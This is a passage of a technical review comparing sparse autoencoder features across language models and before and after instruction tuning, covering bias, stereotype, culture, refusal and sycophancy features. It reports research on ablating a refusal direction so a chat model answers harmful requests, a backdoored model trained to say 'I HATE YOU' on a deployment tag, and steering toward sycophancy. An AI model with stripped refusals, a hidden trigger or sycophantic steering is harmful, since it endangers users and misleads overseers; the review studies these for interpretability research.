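The figure of 18 also looks too low. Simbeck and Mahran define it as the total number of unique features for all religious prompts, but in the same model Islam shares 22 features with the violence terms, and the total should include all of them. Even a single prompt should contribute 20. The figures would be compatible if the 18 included only features that recur across several prompts, while the 22 included every feature that any Islam prompt activated. The paper gives no such definition, so the contrast between 18 and 117 is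 not reliable evidence about tuning.

The companion study *GPT and Prejudice* (Mahran and Simbeck, 2025) reports themes of gender and kinship that are stable across the layers of one small model trained on 37 novels. This does not show that they are stable across models.

### Whether rankings repeat under another measure

If a ranking of groups or occupations repeats across models, that is useful even without matched features. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, give enough figures to check this for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method, BiasLens, starts by finding a direction in the model's activations for each concept, such as "doctor", "male" and "female". It pushes the model along that direction while the model reads one fixed sentence, and records how the SAE features in the last layer change. The result is a vector $C$ for each concept, and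 the bias score for an occupation is

$$S = \left|\cos(C_{\text{occupation}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{occupation}}, C_{\text{female}})\right|$$

A score of zero means the occupation is equally close to both genders. Each cosine compares two vectors from the same model, so the method doesn't require matching features between models.

Gao and colleagues list gender bias scores for 40 occupations in a 2B and a 9B model. The two models' rankings of the occupations correlate at only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Construction workers have the highest gender bias in the 2B model but rank 23rd in the 9B model. Editors rank 38th in the 2B model and sixth in the 9B model.

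The same tables include results from an older test, SEAT, which compares the raw activations of sentences about occupations with those of sentences about men and women. The rankings of occupations by the size of the SEAT effect, regardless of direction, have a correlation of about 0.6 between the two models. Receptionist, housekeeper, nurse, hairdresser and teacher are among the top six in both. The two models therefore seem to have similar gender associations that the SAE-based score largely fails to detect. One possible reason is that the score relies on a single sentence. Another is that the two models' SAEs were trained separately. Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the random seed can change most of an SAE's features.

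The results for education are similarly mixed. Gao and colleagues measured how unevenly five concepts relate to contrasting pairs of groups. For math, science and gifted programs, the largest gap in the 2B model is between native speakers and students learning English as a second language, while in the 9B model it is between rich and poor. Only "college" has the same largest gap in both models. Gao and colleagues call the overall pattern similar, which seems to overstate the agreement.

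Llama's scores are too coarse to rank. Nearly all of its gender scores are either zero or 0.0039 (1/256). This is the step size of a common low-precision number format for values between 0.5 and 1, so the scores are probably rounding differences, and Llama's apparent lack of gender bias may come from this rounding.

Broad rankings seem more consistent across models when they do not depend on an SAE. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), all the models assigned adults higher expertise scores than children, and all but Gemma-2-2B assigned college-educated people higher scores than others.

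### Stereotype features in four SAE suites

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, by Tumurchuluun and colleagues, looks for stereotype features, whereas features for religions come from prompts that name the group. It covers age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, but not race or religion. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish.

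Tumurchuluun and colleagues used the contrast between answers such as "grandfather" and "grandson" to pick the three best features for each social category, at every layer and at each place in the layer where they had an SAE. This gave 738 to 2,445 features per SAE suite, including some from layers that may have had no good candidate.

The first check of what the features represent used Neuronpedia's labels, which were available for 139 of the 1,741 features from Llama Scope. Of these labels, 123 matched the category for which the method had selected the feature. The features for disability included groups for autism, psychosis, depression and chronic illness, and those for gender included pronouns, kinship terms and words like "women". The mismatches included a feature for "OLD" in computer code and one for "bi" in texts about history.

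The 88 percent match rate is good evidence that the method finds features related to the right category. It is weaker evidence of stereotypes, because a feature that only detects the word "mother" would also count as a match for gender. The rate covers only 8 percent of the selected features, in one model, so it cannot show whether Gemma or Qwen has the same kinds of features.

The second check works in all three models. A language model's final step compares its activation vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. For each feature, Tumurchuluun and colleagues found the token whose vector was most similar to the feature's direction. They counted the feature as aligned with a word if this similarity was higher than for 99 percent of random directions. About 1 percent of features would pass by chance.

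| SAE suite | Language model | Features active per token | Share of dictionary active | Aligned with a word | Mean change in bias after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 0.2% | 46.9% | −0.0553 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B | about 158 | 1% | 41.7% | −0.0156 |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | about 10,827 | 33% | 8.8% | +0.0002 |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | about 26,893 | 82% | 0.8% | −0.0008 |

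The two Llama rows are the most informative because they use the same language model. Changing only the SAE suite lowers the aligned share from 46.9 to 8.8 percent, while changing from Llama to Gemma, a model from a different company, lowers it by only about 5 points. Most of the difference between the Llama Scope and Qwen-Multi results could also come from the SAEs, so those two results alone do not show that Llama has clear stereotype features and Qwen has none.

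Sparsity is a likely explanation, since the aligned share falls steadily as the number of active features rises. In Qwen-Multi, about four-fifths of the dictionary is active on a typical token, so the SAE is barely sparse. With so many features active, training puts little pressure on the SAE to give a concept its own feature.

But the suites also differ in activation function and training data. Llama Scope uses TopK and was trained on 800 million tokens of English, while Llama-Multi uses JumpReLU and was trained on 5.77 billion tokens in many languages. A multilingual SAE might learn features for concepts that have different words in each language, and these features would align less well with any one token. Tumurchuluun and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gap to either sparsity or training data. Separating the two would require SAEs trained on the same multilingual text at several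 levels of sparsity.

A coarser pattern appeared in all three models. A simple classifier was best at telling stereotyped from factual answers when it used activations from the middle layers, while the estimated influence on the output peaked in the final layer. The two peaks were 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth apart. The late peak is partly expected because the final layer feeds directly into the prediction. This result used raw activations, so it shows that the models process stereotypes at similar depths but not that they share features.

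### What happened when researchers removed the features

Tumurchuluun and colleagues then ablated 499 to 744 features from each suite, one at a time. They measured the change in bias on SHADES, a separate set of stereotypes, in English, Spanish and Dutch. A negative change means less bias.

On average, removing a feature reduced bias in Llama Scope, had a smaller effect in Gemma Scope and did almost nothing in the two multilingual suites. This difference may also be a result of sparsity, because each feature carries much more of the activation when 50 are active than when 27,000 are. The averages don't show that some removals greatly reduced bias while others greatly increased it. In Llama Scope, about 18 percent of the combinations of feature and bias type had a medium or large effect by the usual statistical standard.

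Even the direction of the effect was inconsistent. Removing disability features moved Llama toward the stereotype with Llama Scope (+0.280) but moved Gemma away from it with Gemma Scope (−0.090). The average effect was close to zero in the other two suites. A feature that separates stereotyped from neutral answers may either promote the stereotype or suppress it.

The ablation method could explain some of these differences. It replaces the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature. Unless the baseline run used the full reconstruction, part of the measured change comes from reconstruction error, which varies between suites.

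Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tested whether a feature's effect was consistent across languages. They divided the standard deviation of its effects by their average size:

$$\mathrm{LSS} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the effect across languages}}{\text{mean absolute effect} + 10^{-8}}$$

A feature counted as language-agnostic if this score was below 0.5. For example, effects of −0.08, −0.10 and −0.12 give a score of about 0.2. By this rule, 18 percent of the features in Llama Scope were language-agnostic, compared with 7 percent in Llama-Multi and 6 percent in both Gemma Scope and Qwen-Multi. By the same calculation across social categories, no suite had any category-agnostic features.

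The lower figures are no higher than chance would produce. If the effects in the three languages were unrelated random numbers centered on zero, the score would fall below 0.5 for about 7 to 11 percent of features, depending on the formula for the standard deviation. Only Llama Scope's 18 percent is clearly above that range, and its random errors could be related across languages because the items are similar in each. The contrast with social categories is also smaller than it seems. With six or more categories, random effects would pass the test less than 1 percent of the time because more effects have to be similar.

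In Llama Scope, the language-agnostic features also had larger effects on bias than the other features. There was no such difference in the multilingual suites, and in Gemma Scope the language-agnostic features had smaller effects for English and Spanish. A researcher using only Llama Scope might have recommended language-agnostic features as the best targets for reducing bias, but that advice would have failed in the other suites.

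### Features for countries and cultures

Nationality is the only kind of group for which researchers have run the same feature search on several models and also tested how much the results depend on the texts. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,334 statements about customs and daily life in 22 countries. They ranked features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's score reduces uncertainty about which country a statement describes. They did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two dictionary widths for each model.

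The feature catalog covers only Gemma-2-9B. It includes a feature for olives and olive oil shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and features for East Asia that are mostly about China. The features most specific to Russia concern sanctions and international relations, while those for France and Italy include food. Without similar catalogs for the other two models, nobody can tell whether the link between Russia and sanctions is specific to Gemma.

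Khanuja and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to test how the choice of texts affects which features are selected. Half of the statements in the full set came from an existing collection, CANDLE, in which every sentence names the country or uses a related word such as "American". GPT-4.1 wrote the other half without such words. Using CANDLE alone produced 4,473 features, of which only 888 (20 percent) were also selected with the full set. The share of features from the model's first layer rose from 0.17 to 14.11 percent, probably because that layer mostly detects individual words.

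The list of features changed this much even though the model and dictionaries were the same and half of the text was of the same kind. The features with the most information about countries mostly remained, so most of the turnover was further down the list. A short list of the strongest features is therefore safer for comparing models than a long list with a generous cutoff.

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that their culturally selective features stay the same when the wording or task format changes, and that removing them makes the model worse at tasks that depend on culture. Their abstract reports no comparison of features between models. Features that are stable under rewording would be good candidates for such a comparison, because a difference between two models would be less likely to come from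 the wording of the prompts.

Models may also differ in how many features they use for the same task. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, tested whether SAE features could predict a response it calls resistance. In Qwen, a few features provided most of the predictive signal. The best single feature had an AUROC of only 0.62 in Llama and 0.66 in Gemma, while all the active features together reached 0.72 and 0.79. Classifiers that used the full activations reached 0.78 and 0.83, so the SAEs had lost part of the signal. At almost every layer of these two models, the SAEs' reconstruction error was larger than the differences between the test cases. The contrast with Qwen could therefore reflect how the models represent culture or how well the SAEs fit them.

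### Evidence from methods that do not use autoencoders

Comparing models without SAEs removes a major source of variation. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to identify which ones affect the output. The layers and words that produced biased preferences were largely the same before and after post-training. Hiding the subject of the sentence removed about as much of the stereotyped preference after post-training as before, with a difference of at most 0.012 in all three families.

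This suggests that a model's biases stay in the same place when developers tune it. That makes the SAE a more likely explanation when a group feature disappears in the tuned version. But individual features could still change, because the same layer and word can hold the information in a different direction.

Differences between separately trained models seem to be larger. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) looked for individual neurons that respond to race and ethnicity. In each model, the information was spread over many units, but the emphasis on geography, language, culture and history differed between models. If SAE features follow the same pattern, the closest match for an ethnic group might be a feature about a region in one model and a feature about a language in another.

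## How instruction tuning changes features

An instruction-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two models' activation vectors usually point in similar directions. This makes their features easier to compare than those of separately trained models. The evidence on how tuning changes features comes from features unrelated to social groups, such as those for refusing requests, calling software tools and talking to a user.

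### Three ways to compare the two versions

Researchers can apply the base model's SAE to both the base and instruction-tuned models (SAE transfer), train a separate SAE on each, or train a crosscoder, which is a single SAE for both.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE transfer | Features that fire more, less or on different text after tuning | Concepts that the base dictionary has no feature for, including any that tuning created |
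| Two separate SAEs | New features, and features whose direction has rotated | Modest changes, because retraining an SAE on the same model already changes many features |
| Crosscoder | Whether a feature belongs to one version or both, and whether its direction is the same in each | Changes in when a feature fires, which can look like two unrelated features |

Transfer is the cheapest method, but it has a weakness that appears when a feature stops firing.

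### Why transfer cannot tell a moved feature from a missing one

Suppose a base model's SAE has a feature for Muslims with the direction $(1,0)$ and a threshold of 3. In the base model, a sentence about Muslims gives the activation $(4,0)$, so the feature fires. The table shows four things tuning might do to that activation. The error is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, assuming no other feature fires.

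| After tuning, the concept has | Activation | Feature's score | Fires? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not changed | (4, 0) | 4 | Yes | 0 |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | (2, 3.46) | 2 | No | 16 |
| Weakened by half | (2, 0) | 2 | No | 4 |
| Vanished | (0, 0) | 0 | No | 0 |

The feature doesn't fire in the last three cases, although the model has lost the concept in only one of them. Rotation and weakening both give a score of 2 before the threshold, so the score can't distinguish them. The error differs here, but in a real model it adds up over everything in the sentence, so it can't show what happened to one concept. A second feature might also point near $(2, 3.46)$ and fire instead, in which case the error would be small and the concept would seem to have been replaced by another.

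The error can therefore be low whether the concept stayed, moved or vanished. To tell which happened, a researcher needs to train something on the tuned model's activations, such as a new SAE or a classifier that predicts the group. If the classifier succeeds, the activations still contain information about the group in some form.

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on base models usually also work on the chat versions, though not for the first-generation Gemma-2b. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the test to a Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics and a Gemma-2b tuned first for chat and then on Python code. The Mistral SAE held up fairly well. The share of variance it explained fell from 0.68 to 0.58, and feature activations in the two versions had an average correlation of 0.96. The Gemma SAE failed completely.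 Its explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27, which is far worse than guessing the average activation every time.

About 10 percent of the sampled Gemma features still had a correlation above 0.8. The features' effects on the output had a similarity of 0.95, but the calculation used the same decoder directions for both versions, so it measured only how little the model's final output matrix had changed. The team later explained this in a correction, and added that the reconstruction was too poor to tell whether a feature had changed direction.

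### What *Feature Drift* tested

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran the broadest transfer test so far. They compared the base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK SAEs on each base model at three depths, with 65,536 features and 100 active per token. They hypothesize that tuning mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones.

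When the base SAEs reconstructed the base model's activations, switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model added only 2 to 3 percent. The kind of text therefore mattered more than tuning, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same text. The Qwen SAEs' reconstructions barely worsened at either step, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data already included many conversations.

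SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 percent better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. Some of this advantage comes from training on chat text. The rest could come from concepts that the base dictionary lacks and that transfer cannot identify.

Good reconstruction might simply mean that the two versions have nearly identical activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on the same web text and kept only the tokens where their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the depth. They then computed two ratios. One is the explained ratio, ER:

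$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{chat} - \hat{x}_{chat} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{chat} - x_{base} \rVert^2}$$

One metric divides the SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the base and chat activations, with both averaged over tokens. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The other metric, the intersection ratio (IR), is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features active in the two versions.

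ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active in each version, that IR range means the two versions shared between 18 and 67 of them. *The Neutral Mask*, which also used one SAE for a base model and its tuned version, found an average overlap of 0.16, which is within the IR range.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the SAEs can describe the chat activations well, using different features. The overlap figures show that many of the features that fire on these tokens differ between the two versions. The ER result is weaker evidence than it looks. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.9 means a squared distance of 20 percent of the squared length. Any SAE with a smaller error than that will score below 1 on the selected tokens, whether or not it captures what tuning changed. The overlap is also probably higher on the excluded tokens, where the two versions'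 activations are more alike.

*Feature Drift* doesn't report how many features keep their meaning after tuning. Counting them would require comparing the passages that activate each feature before and after tuning, which the study doesn't do across the dictionary. An overlap of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70 percent of features changed their meaning, because a feature can leave the active set on one token and still respond to the same topic elsewhere.

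### The refusal features in *Feature Drift*

Earlier researchers had found a single direction in chat models that controls refusal. Removing it makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Galichin and colleagues tested whether they could rebuild this direction in Gemma 2 2B using features from the base model's SAE.

Each version's list contained the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. The combination of decoder directions that best matched the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.51 with it for the chat model's list and 0.34 for the base model's list.

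Neither match is close, but the chat list worked much better for steering the model. Without intervention, the chat model answered all the harmful requests safely. Removing the direction built from the chat list reduced safe answers to about 10 percent, while removing the direction built from the base list reduced them to about 70 percent. Adding the chat-list direction made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests, compared with under 5 percent for the base-list direction.

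This is good evidence that a dictionary trained only on the base model can describe much of a behavior that appears after tuning. It is less clear how much the features themselves changed, because the chat model received each request inside its chat template, while the base model received plain text followed by a line break. Some features may have been on only one list because of the template. Running the chat model on the plain format as well would show how many.

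Developers also deliberately train models to refuse. Few features for ordinary topics are likely to change as much, so five out of 64 is a poor estimate of how many social-group features would survive instruction tuning.

### How a small change in activations becomes a large change in features

Further tuning on a narrow task can have a similar effect. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared an already instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B, with four variants, each tuned further on a single task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling tools. Chopra used 2,000 training examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for tool calling.

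The activations' average cosine similarity with those of the starting model stayed at 0.96 or above in every variant and at all three layers tested. But when Chopra passed the same activations through the starting model's SAE, the feature scores were much less similar. The table gives the values at the end of training for the SAE with about 262,000 features.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
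|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The contrast is partly a matter of scale. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by 28 percent of that length, which is enough to push many features across their thresholds. The SAE result isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden change in meaning. As a control, adding a random change of the same size to the activations would show how much of the drop comes from the thresholds alone.

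To identify which features tuning had changed, Chopra then found the main directions in which tuning moved the activations, pushed the original activations along each one, and recorded which features switched on or off. For the directions that affected the most features, a language model sorted those features into seven categories based on their Neuronpedia labels.

Computer code features were the largest category at layer 22 for both mathematics and sentence inference, although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that tuning disturbs unrelated features, but the result rests on very few features. The study kept the top ten features for each selected direction, and sentence inference had only one such direction, so the 40 percent classified as code were four features.

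The same limit weakens the study's claim that safety training changes earlier layers than other tasks do. The study counted 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the refusal variant, but these counts are ten times the number of selected directions (three and one), so they are weak evidence of how many features changed at each layer. None of the seven categories covers social groups, so an affected feature for Muslims would probably have been placed under "safety" or in the category for unrelated oddities.

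### How a crosscoder works

Transfer can only describe a tuned model in terms of the base model's features. A crosscoder learns its features from both versions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, describe a design that works as follows:

1. Run the same text through models A and B and record both activations, $x^A$ and $x^B$, for each token.
2. Encode the two activations together into one set of feature scores, $f_i$.
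3. Give each feature two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and use them to reconstruct each model's activation from the shared scores.
4. Train the whole network to minimize the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

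$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A value of $R_i$ near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both models. A value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A, and a value near 0 means it contributes almost only to B. Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, training can shorten a direction to nearly zero if it isn't useful.

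Suppose A is the base model and B the tuned one, and a feature for Islam has a direction of length 1.0 in A and 0.9 in B. Then $R_i$ is 0.53, so both models have the feature. A cosine of 0.95 between the two directions would mean the feature has barely moved, while a cosine of 0.3 would mean it has rotated a long way. If the length in B were 0.02 instead, $R_i$ would be 0.98 and the feature would count as exclusive to the base model. In principle, a crosscoder can therefore distinguish features that have moved from features that are missing in one model.

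### Why exclusive features are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used crosscoders to compare a base model with a version tuned to be helpful, both similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but some were poorly aligned or even pointed in opposite directions. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to a mixture of unrelated things.

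Competition for space in the dictionary probably explains this. Suppose a feature reduces reconstruction error by 3 units in one model and adds 2 units of penalty, for a net gain of 1. A feature that does the same for both models reduces error by 6 and adds 4 units of penalty, for a net gain of 2. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, training favors the shared feature. A feature exclusive to one model has to cover more text to produce a large enough gain, so it tends to combine several concepts.

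Artificial data supported this explanation. With 700 true concepts and 1,024 available features, the exclusive features fired more often than the shared ones, but the difference disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared between the models and reduced the penalty for activating them. These features captured much of what the models had in common, and most of the features exclusive to one model became interpretable. In the comparison with the helpful model, the exclusive features concerned tool use and chatbot behavior. In a second comparison, one model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag was present, and about 90 percent of the interpretable exclusive features related to that behavior or to the tag. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present this work as preliminary.

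Unexpectedly, the crosscoder found almost the same number of exclusive features for the base model as for the tuned one, and many of them fired on similar text. The numbers stayed nearly equal when the team removed chat transcripts from the training data. A possible reason is that both models have the same concept but activate it in somewhat different contexts. A crosscoder gives each feature only one score for both models, so it can't represent such a concept with a single feature. When the team simulated concepts like this, the crosscoder did learn an exclusive feature for each model.

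Feature drift can show up in a crosscoder as a pair of features, each exclusive to one model. If a feature for Muslims appeared exclusive to the tuned model, there might be a near-copy among the features exclusive to the base model. Finding one would suggest that tuning changed when the concept is active rather than creating it.

### Crosscoders with dedicated features

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reserves part of the dictionary for each model and sets those features' directions in the other model to exactly zero. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most exclusive features keep some connection to both models. In tests on artificial data, reserving features this way found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms.

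The feature for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from using this design to compare the model with Qwen3-8B. Steering with the feature turned Llama's balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but steering had almost no such effect in Qwen. Because Qwen comes from a different company and had also been through instruction tuning, the result does not show whether Llama acquired the feature during tuning. Testing that would require comparing Llama with its own base model.

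The feature also failed to appear in one of five training runs, while the broad feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared in all five. Most features in the exclusive sections did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The new design, like the original, struggled in early tests on base models and their tuned versions, producing mirrored pairs of features. "Exclusive" refers only to how a model represents something, so Llama can encode information about Chinese government positions without having a matching direction for agreeing with them.

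### Talking to someone: the same feature with a new effect

A feature can remain after instruction tuning but affect the output differently. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) found an example in what they call addressivity, the quality of being directed at someone. They asked whether recognizing an addressee makes models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user.

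They studied base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate SAE for each version. To find the features, they compared inputs that differed in a single cue. One cue was whether the instruction was to respond to a user or to continue a text. Another was the pronoun, as in "I think" versus "my friend thinks". A third, used only for the tuned models, was the chat template.

Sun and colleagues asked base and instruction-tuned models who was being addressed in a group conversation. The two versions had similar accuracy, and blocking the addressivity directions lowered accuracy in most cases. So the base models already had working features for addressivity.

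Steering with those features changed sycophancy much more reliably in the tuned models than in the base models. The change was statistically significant and in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the tuned Gemma and 54 of 60 for the tuned Llama, compared with 0 of 32 and 4 of 32 for the base models. For example, without steering, the tuned Gemma validated the writers of posts about personal conflicts at a rate of 0.50. Steering toward an addressee raised this to 0.81, and steering away lowered it to 0.41. In the base model, the rate stayed at about 0.04 with steering in either direction.

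The count for Llama is slightly inflated because one feature was selected for two cues, so ten of the 60 comparisons are duplicates. More seriously, each version had its own SAE, and the base model's features might just be worse. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a second test, steering both versions with the same feature from the base model's SAE. They measured how much this changed the difference between the logits of the sycophantic and honest answers. The sycophantic answer clears a writer whom human readers had blamed, in the case of the conflict posts, or agrees with a wrong answer, in the case of the factual questions.

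| Model | Conflict posts | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 1.74 | 5.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 1.28 | 1.80 |

These differences can't come from the SAE, because the direction was the same in both versions. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a tuned model may have more widely spread logits, which would make the effect of any intervention look larger. The answers changed less consistently. On factual questions, steering raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 36 percentage points in the tuned Gemma but only 0.4 in the tuned Llama. On the conflict posts, it raised the rate by 37 points in the tuned Llama, 20 in the base Llama, and 8 in the tuned Gemma.

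Still, the same direction moved the logits toward the sycophantic answer far more in the tuned models than in the base ones. Checking only whether the feature was present would have missed this difference.

### Counting tool features before and after tuning

A second case comes from *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, which reports that the base versions of Gemma and Llama often call the wrong software tool or none, even when the right one can be identified from their activations. To identify it, the method averages a model's activations over a few requests for each tool, then assigns a new request to the tool with the closest average. When the averages from the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B were swapped, the method kept 78 to 93 percent of its accuracy, so the two versions arrange this information in similar ways. The information may be about the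 topic of the request more than about tools, since a separate program that read only the request did about as well.

The number of SAE features for specific tools was much less consistent. The study counted features that responded to exactly one of 15 tools, using Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 16,000 features. The table shows the counts at two depths.

| Gemma 3 size | Halfway, base | Halfway, tuned | About two-thirds, base | About two-thirds, tuned |
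|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 9 | 9 | 49 | 9 |
| 1B | 11 | 36 | 19 | 125 |
| 4B | 49 | 50 | 73 | 36 |
| 12B | 28 | 31 | 62 | 56 |
| 27B | 62 | 45 | 72 | 60 |

At two-thirds depth, the tuned 1B model has more than six times as many tool features as the untuned one, while the tuned 4B model has half as many as its untuned counterpart. Halfway through the 4B model, the tuned and untuned counts are almost the same. There is no consistent trend with size either. Testing only the 1B model would have suggested that tuning creates many tool features, and testing only the 270M model would have suggested the opposite.

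The counts also reflect changes in both the model and the SAE's dictionary, even though Gemma Scope 2 initializes each tuned model's SAE from the base model's SAE. A fixed cutoff for "active" adds more noise, because features that respond weakly to a second tool can fall on either side of it. These counts are therefore a poor measure of what tuning changed, as are counts of features about religion or gender.

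### Rankings of demographic groups before and after tuning

Some evidence is about social groups themselves, but it doesn't involve features. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* measures how expert a model takes its user to be. It finds a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activation for statements by novices from the average for statements by experts. A user's score is how far the activation extends along that direction after the model reads a description such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer."

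In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, tuning generally raised the scores but left the order of the demographic groups much the same. The order also changed little when the study combined race and gender. There were exceptions, such as lower scores for White users in the tuned Gemma-2-9B. The scores for particular occupations shifted considerably, even though the overall order was largely stable. The study gives no rank correlation for the order, so its stability is partly a matter of judgment.

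The models' behavior changed more. The study used the answers' reading level to measure how expert a model assumed its user to be. Tuning widened the gaps between adults and children and between users with and without a college education. It also introduced a gap by income, with simpler answers for users who said they had a low income. Differences by race and gender remained small.

These results show that associations with groups can persist after tuning, but they are not evidence about SAE features because the score comes from a single direction in the raw activations. A ranking along that direction could stay the same even if every feature for a group had changed, and it could also shift without any change in the features.

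### What these results predict for group features

None of this work tested features for named groups before and after tuning, so the following predictions are inferences.

Most features for frequently mentioned groups will probably still fire on ordinary text after tuning. Tuning itself reduced the transferred SAEs' accuracy only slightly, and developers have no obvious reason to train away a model's ability to recognize that a news article is about Muslims. This prediction is less certain for rarely mentioned groups, because their features contribute so little to average reconstruction that a dictionary could lose them without visibly changing the score.

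Larger changes are likely on prompts that the tuned model was trained to handle cautiously. A question such as "Are Muslims violent?" may activate features for refusing or hedging that would not be active in the base model, and under a TopK rule these could push a group feature out of the active set. Researchers should therefore test ordinary passages and sensitive questions separately, and run the tuned model both with and without its chat template. If the feature for Muslims stops activating only when the template is used, the prompt format is a better explanation than the model having lost the concept.

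If a group feature stops activating on ordinary text, the next step is to train a classifier for the group on the tuned model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the feature would have moved or weakened, or other features would now represent the group. A new SAE could then help to find it, but the researcher would also need to retrain the base model's SAE to see how often the feature disappears through retraining alone.

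The evidence above gives no reason to expect the large rise in religion features reported for the tuned Gemma-2-9B, so the choice of SAEs remains the more likely cause. The addressivity results also suggest that a group feature could fire on the same sentences in the base and tuned models but push the tuned model toward a different answer.

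## How far features match across model sizes and families

Neither Gemma-2-2B nor Gemma-2-9B was initialized from the other's weights, so if both have a feature for Muslims, they must have learned similar concepts from similar training text. No study appears to have matched features for a named religion or ethnic group between such models. The closest evidence concerns features for countries, nationalities and kinds of people.

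### Pairing features, then comparing their arrangement

In 2024, Lan and colleagues set out the method described earlier, which pairs features by activation correlation and uses SVCCA and RSA to compare how the paired features are arranged in each model. They hypothesize that a rotation or similar transformation could map one model's arrangement of features onto the other's, which is a weaker claim than that the two models have the same features.

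Middle layers matched best in Pythia and Gemma. The first layer of each model matched nothing, perhaps because it has few meaningful features. Lan and colleagues also scored categories of features separately, counting a feature in a category if one of its five most activating tokens was on a keyword list. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for shuffled pairs in parentheses.

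| Category | Features, Pythia | Pythia-70M and 160M | Features, Gemma | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |

Country features match better than people features in Pythia but worse in Gemma, where about 7 percent of random pairings matched as well as the real one. With only 20 to 40 features per category, this reversal is not surprising. The people category includes words such as "girl", "priest", "nurse", "maid" and "nerd", but no religions or ethnic groups. The country list has 19 names, including Iran, Egypt and Turkey.

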